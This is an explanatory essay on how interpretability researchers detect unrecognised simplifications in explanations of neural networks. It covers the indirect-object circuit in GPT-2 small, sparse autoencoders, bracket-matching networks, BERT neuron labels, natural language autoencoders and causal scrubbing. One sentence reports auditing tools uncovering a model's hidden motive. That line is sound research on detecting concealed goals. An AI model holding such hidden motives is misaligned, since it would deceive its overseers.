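# Unknown idealizations in interpretability: how researchers can detect simplifications they have not recognised

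## What is an idealization, and when does it go unrecognised?

The ideal gas law ties together the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in one short equation, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The equation is short because it rests on a false picture, in which the particles of a gas have no size and exert no forces on one another. At low pressure and high temperature the falsehood hardly matters, since real molecules are then mostly far apart. At high pressure it matters a great deal, and physicists turn to other equations, such as van der Waals's:

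(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules and the volume they take up. Van der Waals's equation accounts for the attraction with the constant a and the volume with the constant b. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40.

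A useful falsehood like this is called an idealization, and researchers who study neural networks depend on idealizations too. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure has set, so even its developers cannot tell from those numbers how it arrives at an output. Interpretability researchers try to find out. To explain a network, called the *target model*, they build something simpler, called the *explanation*, such as a diagram of the few parts that seem to matter or a list of the concepts the network seems to track. Every explanation misdescribes its target model somewhere. Physicists know what the ideal gas law gets wrong and roughly at which pressures to stop trusting it, but interpretability researchers often know neither about their own explanations, because some of the distortions come from the software or the test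 sentences and nobody on the project chose them.

### Distortion, omission and approximation

An idealization is a way in which an explanation represents its target inaccurately, usually for simplicity, rather than just leaving something out. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Underground map, which idealizes winding tunnels by drawing them as straight lines. The map also omits a lot, but those omissions aren't idealizations.

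Philosophers call pure omission "abstraction". On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, an abstraction leaves out some aspects of a system and contains nothing false about the others. A model that gives only the positions of the planets over time is an abstraction. A model of skating that treats the ice as frictionless is an idealization, because real ice has a little friction. An abstraction can easily become an idealization, though, and some philosophers allow that an abstraction can be false when it neglects something with a causal role. Suppose a researcher publishes a diagram of 26 parts of a network and claims that they contribute to some behaviour. The diagram simply leaves out the other parts. But if the researcher claims that the 26 parts produce the behaviour on their own, the diagram implies that the others play no role, which may be false.

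Idealization also differs from approximation. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the target itself and "idealization" for a second system whose properties describe the target inexactly. Saying that a pendulum's period is roughly two seconds is an approximation. If we instead reason about a pendulum with a point-sized bob on a massless string, we are using an idealization, because we have introduced an imaginary pendulum to stand for the real one.

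In interpretability, the stand-in is often a real piece of software. A researcher may build a simplified copy of a network whose outputs come within a few percent of the original's. That closeness is an approximation, and anyone can measure it. But the copy also has its own internal workings, which a researcher can easily mistake for the original's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that only produce the same outputs as a network from those that also follow the same steps. For example, one can get 24 by multiplying six by four or by counting. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation's outputs match the target model's under a stated test. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the explanation reaches those outputs by the same steps.

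### Can an idealization be unintended?

Sullivan defines idealizations as intentional distortions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls them deliberate. On that definition, an unnoticed idealization is almost a contradiction in terms. However, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats idealizations as features of a scientific model that misrepresent its target, without requiring the modeller to intend or notice the misrepresentation.

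Requiring intention would keep ordinary mistakes out of the definition of an idealization, but so would requiring that the distortion make the explanation simpler or easier to obtain. A physicist who misreads a pressure gauge has not idealized the gas, because the misreading does neither.

In many cases, someone intended the distortion, but not the person who now relies on it. An engineer designing an analysis tool holds one part of the network fixed because the calculation is otherwise intractable, and documents this. Another team uses the tool and publishes a diagram, which a reader takes for a picture of the network. By then, everyone discussing the diagram treats the assumption as a fact about the network. Datasets can have the same effect. Whoever wrote the test sentences may have wanted them short and easy to score, but if every sentence shares a property, later users can't see from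 the dataset that it could have been different.

Idealizations that come from habit are harder to trace, because researchers may never have decided to make them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers speak of finding the right way to divide a network into parts, as if there were exactly one. Biologists, by contrast, study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues think unexamined assumptions of this kind may guide interpretability research. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues, from outside philosophy, that the field's core assumptions are often implicit, and that theorists could help by formalising them and, where necessary, challenging them.

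An *unknown idealization* is a distortion of this kind that the researchers giving the explanation have not recognised, often because they inherited it from a tool or a dataset. It differs from other idealizations in that its users believe the false model is true. Liu observes in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism* that everyone involved knows the ideal gas model is false of real gases, whereas at least some scientists regard the law of inertia, also a product of idealization, as true of nature. Sullivan has proposed a framework for the separate question of whether the falsehood does any harm.

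### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards and has become a standard specimen. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Twelve layers then update these lists one after another. Each layer has twelve *attention heads* and a block known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and their outputs add to what is already there:

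h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The numbers at any such intermediate point are *activations*. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights, called its attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. The MLP transforms each position separately. The network also rescales its activations, a step called normalisation. It then turns its final list of numbers into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

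A single number in one of these lists rarely means much to a human reader, because the same artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns in the activations that each stand for one concept. (They also use the word for a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph, and Williams and colleagues complain with some justice that the two uses get in each other's way.)

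Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the tools for finding features. The best known is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active features. It encodes a list of activations h as a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and produces from z a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

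‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths, so it grows when many features are active, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. A *transcoder* has a similar design, but researchers train it to predict the output of a layer, usually an MLP, from that layer's input. Its features are meant to describe a step of the computation, but a transcoder can match the MLP's outputs while computing them differently.

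Researchers build a *replacement model* by swapping a network's MLPs for transcoders. They can then take one prompt, trace which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. Tracing through a whole network is hard, so they simplify it. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original network computed for that prompt, and add a correction at each layer for the transcoders' errors. With these changes, the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

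A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers take to carry out one behaviour. Researchers look for circuits mainly with attribution graphs and *interventions*, in which they change some activations during a run and observe what follows. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zeros, an average, or activations from a run on another input.

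### The indirect object circuit

Most readers will complete "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". GPT-2 small does too, and how it does so has been studied more closely than any of its other behaviours. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

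A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that the network does roughly this, with 26 attention heads in seven classes. They worked backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced the signal from one head to a later component with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the margin fell.

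At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads put most of their attention on the first "John" and record its position. Induction Heads, known from other work for continuing repeated sequences, supply much the same information here, with help from Previous Token Heads. At the end of the sentence, four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this information to steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to into the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right answer, which Wang and colleagues speculate helps the network to hedge. Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name but take over when an experimenter removes the regular Name Mover Heads.

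To test the circuit, the team replaced all the attention heads outside it with averages. The remaining heads kept 87% of the margin. They also listed what they had not explained, including what the MLPs contribute and why the S-Inhibition Heads have their attention patterns.

The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which audits the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. This does not necessarily conflict with the 99.3% figure, which measures only how often one name outscored the other.

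Some assumptions about the same circuit are stated and tested. Wang and colleagues said that the Name Movers copy names, then computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Physicists can similarly test the ideal gas law by deriving the correction terms for interacting particles and checking that they shrink to nearly zero at low pressure.

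Other assumptions are stated but untested, or only partly tested. The circuit consists of attention heads, and the team wrote that they had left the MLPs alone. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little damage, which partly justified this choice. But removing all the MLPs after the first left the network unable to do the task, and the paper leaves their role for future work. Much broader assumptions are in the same position. According to Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the field depends on assuming that some algorithm simpler than the whole network explains its behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes that algorithm. They cite studies in which engineers removed much of a network with little loss. These studies support the assumptions but don't settle them for any given behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a conjecture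 that humans can understand the algorithms, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it.

Some assumptions are never stated. They are hard to illustrate because giving an example means stating one, but the indirect object prompts come close. Each prompt uses one name twice and another name once. "The name that occurs once" and "the person who receives the milk" are always the same person, so the data can't distinguish an explanation based on one from an explanation based on the other. Wang and colleagues noticed this and also tried sentences in which both names repeat. Researchers who had not thought of such sentences would have had no reason to mention the limitation.

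An assumption that was once stated can also go unrecognised later. Barez and colleagues describe at length the assumptions behind attribution graphs, but a graph pasted into a talk or a blog post does not come with a list of those assumptions.

### Where the simplifications enter

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders build their output as a weighted sum of fixed directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ..., where each φ is a direction and each α is its strength on the current input. This assumes that a concept keeps the same direction in every context and varies only in strength. If a network stored a concept along a curve, these tools would still return a set of straight directions, because they can't return anything else. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

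The tools also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. In the standard sparse autoencoder, researchers choose a number, λ, that sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Other versions keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. In both cases the training procedure imposes the sparsity, so finding only a few active features is not in itself evidence that the network uses only a few. Circuit research makes a similar assumption about components, that a few heads produce the behaviour being studied and the others can be ignored.

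An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it describes what the network computes given where its attention heads attended, but not why they attended there. This is a large omission for the indirect object task, where the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the Name Movers' attention. The graph could show "Mary" passing from the start of the sentence to the output, but it would not show the step that selected Mary over John as influencing anything. Researchers also freeze the normalisation factors, which assumes that these factors would have stayed the same if the features had been different. The graph no longer describes the network after an intervention large enough to change these factors.

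Researchers use a set of prompts to define the behaviour that a circuit is supposed to explain. For example, fifteen templates are used to represent indirect object identification in English, but all the names in them are one token long and the subject always gives something to the other person. Researchers who generalise from these templates assume that the network would use the same parts on other sentences.

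To ablate a head, a researcher has to choose what replaces its output. Using zeros assumes that zero is neutral, but later components may rely on the head's usual output as a roughly constant background, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used averages instead. An average over a set of sentences removes what varies among them and keeps what they share. All of the task's own sentences repeat a name, and averaging over them would have preserved that information in every ablation, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. These sentences still share the templates' grammar and have names where the templates call for them, so the ablated heads still supply that information to the circuit. The choice of sentences therefore affects which information the circuit must account for.

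An attention head can matter at one word and do nothing at the next. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a head at each position as a separate item, and averaged within one template at a time so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Researchers who pool the positions assume that a head does the same thing throughout the sentence. In their circuit, the Duplicate Token Heads matter at the second "John" and the Name Movers at the last word, so pooling would dilute their effects with positions where they do nothing. Averaging over prompts involves a similar assumption. The 87% figure compares the circuit's mean margin with the full network's, so a circuit whose margin was too large on half the sentences and too small by the same amount on the other half would score 100%.

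## Does the explanation hold on inputs it was not built from?

Wang and colleagues found their indirect object circuit with sentences from fifteen templates, and the 87% they reported comes from sentences of the same kind. The simplest way to look for a distortion that nobody has noticed is to change the sentences. Researchers run the explanation as a model in its own right, run the target model on the same inputs, and count how often the two agree:

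agreement on D = (inputs in D on which both give the same output) / (all inputs in D)

Here D is a set of test inputs. Researchers compute the agreement first on inputs like those used to build the explanation, then on inputs unlike them, which are called *out of distribution*. If the explanation depends on something peculiar to the first set, agreement should fall on the second. A good explanation also has to reproduce the network's mistakes, because agreement is measured against the network's output rather than the right answer.

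### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried this on a very small network that predicts the next bracket in a string. In a balanced string such as ([])[], every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and pairs can sit inside other pairs. Their language had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The network had two layers, with one attention head in each, and learned from 200,000 strings. Friedman and colleagues scored it on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, where it has to look far back to find the right type.

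Brackets suit this check because an experimenter can control exactly how a new input differs from the old ones. One test set reused the structures of training strings (their order of opening and closing brackets) but changed the bracket types. A second set used structures that never occurred in training. A third nested brackets more than ten levels deep, the maximum in training. The network made no mistakes on familiar structures and almost none on new ones, and it got about 75% of the deeper strings right.

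It seems to solve the task in two steps. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the attention head in the second layer then looks back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues wanted to know how well simplified versions of that second head would stand in for the real one. An attention head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at each position it can attend to, and gives more attention to positions where the dot product q·k is larger. They simplified this in three ways:

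- **Projection.** They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few directions that account for most of the variation. If the columns of V are those directions, the score q·k becomes (Vᵀq)·(Vᵀk), and the head ignores everything else in the vectors. Researchers do much the same when they plot activations on two or three axes and interpret the plot.
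- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and keys into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position and none to the others. Unlike the other two methods, this one uses no data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the projected version made nearly the same predictions as the full network on familiar structures. A researcher who tested only those structures would have concluded that four dimensions explain the head. But on new structures, the full network was still almost always right, and the projected version often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap.

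Matching brackets always have an even number of positions between them, and whether the depth is odd or even shows up strongly in the queries and keys. When the simplified heads made errors, they tended to look too far back, by an even number of positions, which suggests that they kept this coarse signal but blurred the finer differences between depths. The coarse signal was usually enough on familiar structures.

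One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the network well on familiar and new structures, but on the deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the network. In some of these strings, the network's real head gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other positions enough to make the answer wrong. One-hot attention removed the attention to other positions, so it got these strings right.

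A researcher who relied on the projected version would infer that the network had learned little beyond the structures in its training data, and would underestimate what it can do. One who relied on the one-hot version would trust the network on deeply nested strings that it gets wrong. Testing the one-hot version for accuracy alone would make this worse, because its departure from the network would look like an improvement.

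Friedman and colleagues then trained networks with four layers and four heads per layer to predict the next character in Java functions, and projected one head at a time. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had never seen. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect on agreement, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

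The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. For repeated names, cutting a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unseen languages. That head appears to be an induction head, like those in the indirect object circuit. Averaging over all heads and characters would have hidden most of these differences.

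One possible cause is that the researchers fitted the projection and the clusters to training data, in which case more varied data might close some of the gap. But a feature can also matter a great deal for unfamiliar inputs while accounting for little of the variation in the activations, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will discard it. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with the retina. They long studied it with simple bars and grids, which could not reveal that some cells respond to an object moving differently from its background, and they found those cells only later.

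Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

### The neuron that seemed to detect song titles

Many explanations are phrases, such as "this neuron detects song titles". Researchers can't run a phrase as software, but they can use it to predict which texts will activate the neuron, then check those predictions on new texts.

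Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how easily an explanation can fail on inputs it was not built from. BERT is an early language model from Google. For each sentence, they took a summary vector of 768 numbers from its last layer, treated each number as a neuron, and read the sentences that activated a given neuron most. This was and still is a common way to guess what a neuron responds to.

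Neuron 221 responded most to a different kind of text in each of three datasets, and the top examples from any one of them would have supported a confident label. Among questions from Quora, it responded most to ones about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, its top sentences described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

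Neuron 221 was not unusual, since a typical neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the ten that most activated a neuron or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. But directions picked at random also produced patterns 82% of the time, even though there was no reason to expect them to represent anything.

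Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of English, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector alone. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

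Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Some labels based on one dataset may therefore be correct, but a researcher can't tell which ones from that dataset alone.

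They advised using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and focused on neurons that promote one particular next word. The paper argues that this may avoid the illusion, but concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest values in only one kind of text.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers today mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders. These can number in the millions, so researchers use language models to write the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description as its label. A language model then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between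 the predicted and actual activations.

This procedure includes a test on new inputs, but the choice of inputs determines how hard the test is. Suppose a feature responds to coffee and its label is "drinks". If the passages that don't activate the feature are a random sample, few will mention any drink, so "drinks" will score nearly as well as "coffee". Passages about tea, which researchers would call hard negatives, would show that the label is too broad.

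*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how researchers now guard against labels scoring well on easy tests. It uses passages from separate articles to write and test the labels. The labelling model is given examples of weak activations as well as the strongest ones, whereas the BERT annotators saw only the strongest. A different language model tests the label, and the hard negatives are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every label as a hypothesis and adds that the test must fit the claim. For example, a feature for a point of grammar should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not.

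Even so, the old problems remain. Ronge and colleagues examined features from a public sparse autoencoder for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, and found unexpected activations like the one in their title, as well as features on similar themes that were hard to tell apart. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported a modern counterpart to the BERT result about random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they found that autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A scoring model might also rely on regularities in how the test passages were assembled, without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines such shortcuts.

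### Activations turned into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduces a tool from Anthropic that writes whole paragraphs about an activation. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text, and the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from that text alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The versions trained for three of Anthropic's Claude models recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

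This training doesn't require the text to be true, but each activation comes from a known passage, so researchers can check the text's claims about that passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this and found many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. For their Claude Opus 4.6 version, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually close to the passage's actual content. For example, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle for a passage about Korean historical records that didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an odder example in which the text about a rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the input.

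The researchers hoped the reconstructor might help sort true claims from false ones, since a false claim should contribute little to rebuilding the activation. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Repetition was a better sign, as claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. Anthropic reads the texts for themes and then looks for other evidence.

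The verbalizer could not produce readable text without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to guess what a language model would be using to predict the next word. They wrote that this step introduces "unknown biases" and that they had not studied it carefully.

In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested the effect of initialization on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, because a constant sentence doesn't help identify an activation. They then initialized a verbalizer with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, although only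 0.7% of its claims about the passage were true. Only 7.6% of the ordinary version's claims were true, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

Zhang and Turner suggest that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from false text mainly because the text contains a few accurate fragments, particularly the last word of the passage, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly. False claims may also vary with the passage in ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

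Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), an outside group, reached similar results in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, using the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for public models. The source passage contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. An unsupported claim could still be true of the network, which may represent things that the passage never mentions. The texts were still informative, since a language model that saw only the text could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders with the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen no such rise in false claims on the larger Claude models, so the trend may depend on the model.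 Neither group found that better reconstruction made the claims more reliable.

Changing the training helps somewhat. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstruction target with one that rewards text for narrowing down the range of possible activations. This reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it throughout mostly made them vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbalizer incorrectly generated the names Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy throughout produced only "likely university setting".

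Bazzani and Mossing also found that, after the first fifth of training, the texts became less informative about things an investigator would want to know, such as when a book was written or how the network might have solved a maths problem, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) therefore judges each claim separately instead of accepting a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole text.

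All these checks compare the text with the passage. A more demanding check is whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the network will do when the passage changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, started from experiments in which an investigator edited a prompt and measured how often a model then behaved in a certain way. They turned the results into claims that a specific edit changes that rate. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved the rate by at most 15. One true claim is that renaming a function's parameters from max and min to a and b changes whether the model misstates the function's range. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one worth testing. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several tools for reading activations,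 including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage on this test over reading the transcript alone.

Such texts may still be a good source of hypotheses. In one of Anthropic's tests, automated investigators without access to the training data uncovered a model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time when they had the autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But providing an occasional useful lead is a much weaker achievement than describing what the network computes.

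### Choosing the inputs

Researchers decide which inputs count as new, and an assumption that shaped the explanation can also shape that decision. One-hot attention passed tests on both familiar and new structures. If Friedman and colleagues had not thought to test deeper nesting, they would have reported a faithful simplification, with an out-of-distribution test as support. Hard negatives for feature labels have a similar weakness when researchers choose them by searching for similar features in the same autoencoder. If the autoencoder has merged two concepts into one feature, the search can't find a neighbouring feature that separates them.

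If the test inputs are too strange, a mismatch may reveal little about the explanation. On gibberish, for example, a network's output may follow no rule that anyone wants to explain. Friedman and colleagues therefore used only inputs to which they could expect the network to generalise to some extent. Researchers also have to work out what caused a mismatch. Friedman and colleagues had to compare the attention patterns of the original and simplified heads before they could connect the errors to odd and even depths.

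Comparing outputs, even on every possible input, cannot distinguish between two procedures that always give the same answers. A programmer would normally match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket network seems instead to work out the current depth and look back for the latest opening bracket at that depth. If carried out perfectly, both procedures give the same answer for every balanced string, so a description of the network as using a stack would pass every test that compares outputs. A replacement model can likewise match all of a network's outputs through different steps. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine or intervene on those intermediate steps.

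## Does the explanation predict what happens when the model is altered?

Changing the bracket network's activations can help settle whether it uses a stack or keeps track of depth. If the network attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth, then writing a different depth into the query at one position should make the attention head attend to a different bracket, and a researcher can use the depth explanation to predict which one.

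An explanation also implies that many changes should have little effect. If it leaves an attention head out of a circuit, replacing that head's output on one sentence with its output on another should make little difference. Researchers rarely write these implications down, because they concern everything the explanation doesn't mention. But a program can generate the changes from the explanation, so nobody has to suspect a component before testing it. This makes interventions well suited to finding unknown idealizations.

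### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, describes a procedure for doing this. Suppose a network receives three numbers. A researcher thinks that activation A records whether the first number is above 3, that B does the same for the second, and that D records whether at least one of them is. On this hypothesis, the third number and another activation, C, don't matter. The test has four steps:

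1. **State the hypothesis as a graph.** The researcher draws the network's computation as a graph, draws the explanation as a smaller graph, and matches each node of the explanation to a node of the network.
2. **List the interchangeable activations.** On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3, so A's activation on one should serve equally well on the other. C's activation on any input should do as well as its activation on any other.
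3. **Swap them.** Starting at the output and working back, the program replaces each activation with a random choice from those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It makes all these swaps in the same run.
4. **Measure the performance kept.** If the hypothesis is right, the network should do its task about as well as before.

The swaps pile up quickly. In one of Redwood's tests, a single run combined activations from as many as 51 different inputs. The score is

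share of performance kept = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. L_model is the loss of the untouched network and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss when the researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs, so that the network's predictions have nothing to do with them. A score of 100% means that the swaps did no harm overall. The score can also go above 100% or below zero.

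Calling a component unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task. Redwood chose random activations over zeros or averages because a random draw removes that information while keeping the activation typical of the network.

In a simple case, any of these replacements will do. Take a system whose output is

Y = A + 0.5B

where A and B are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose an explanation ignores B and gives the output as A. Replacing B with a random draw B′ changes the output by 0.5(B′ − B). Half the time B′ equals B and nothing happens. Otherwise the output moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 0.5. Replacing B with its average, zero, always moves the output by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25. The random draw has the larger effect because B′ brings in variation of its own, but either result reveals the omission,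 since both would be zero if B really didn't matter.

What the researcher measures can matter more than the choice of replacement. Here Y always has the same sign as A, so a researcher who recorded only whether the output was positive would find that ignoring B did not reduce the explanation's accuracy.

### A network that checks brackets

Redwood first tried the method on a three-layer network that judges whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The team already had an explanation of the network from earlier, less formal work. The team numbered layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

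The simplest hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets while head 2.1 checks their order. It scored 88%. The score rose to 93% when the team added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The team had already seen signs of this check in the heads' outputs, and said the 88% score alone would not have made it clear that the hypothesis was missing something.

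They then made the explanation more specific. Describing how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from a head in the first layer brought the score back down to 88%. Describing head 2.1's position-by-position check brought it down to 77%. This second description used an idealized first-layer head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and later positions and ignores earlier ones. The real head gives earlier positions some attention, and allowing for this raised the score to 84%. By patching one position at a time, the team also found that the marker at the end of the string carries information about the last bracket. The final hypothesis, which combined both descriptions, scored 72%.

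These percentages are easy to overrate. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would score about 87% on the same scale. It would score this well because the network is nearly always confident, and confident wrong answers give the shuffled baseline a very high loss. The network scrubbed under the final hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.57 for the constant guess. The team acknowledged this but argued that the result was still meaningful, because the scrubbed network was also very confident and its mistakes therefore raised its loss sharply.

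### What induction heads read

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. If "Dursley" appeared earlier as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head at the next "urs" attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it.

On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so "ley" carries the mark "comes after urs". The induction head takes its query from the current token, its key from that mark, and its value, the information it copies, from the token it attends to. The Redwood team tested these three claims separately and then together. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text had raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each hypothesis's score is the percentage of that increase it recovered.

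| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

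Because the scores were low, the team looked for what the standard account had left out. Heads in the first layer often attend partly to the current token, so they alter its representation in a regular way before an induction head uses it. Including this effect raised the combined score from 35% to 62%. The induction heads also seemed to match several tokens in a row, as other researchers had suggested, and including this as well raised the score to 76%.

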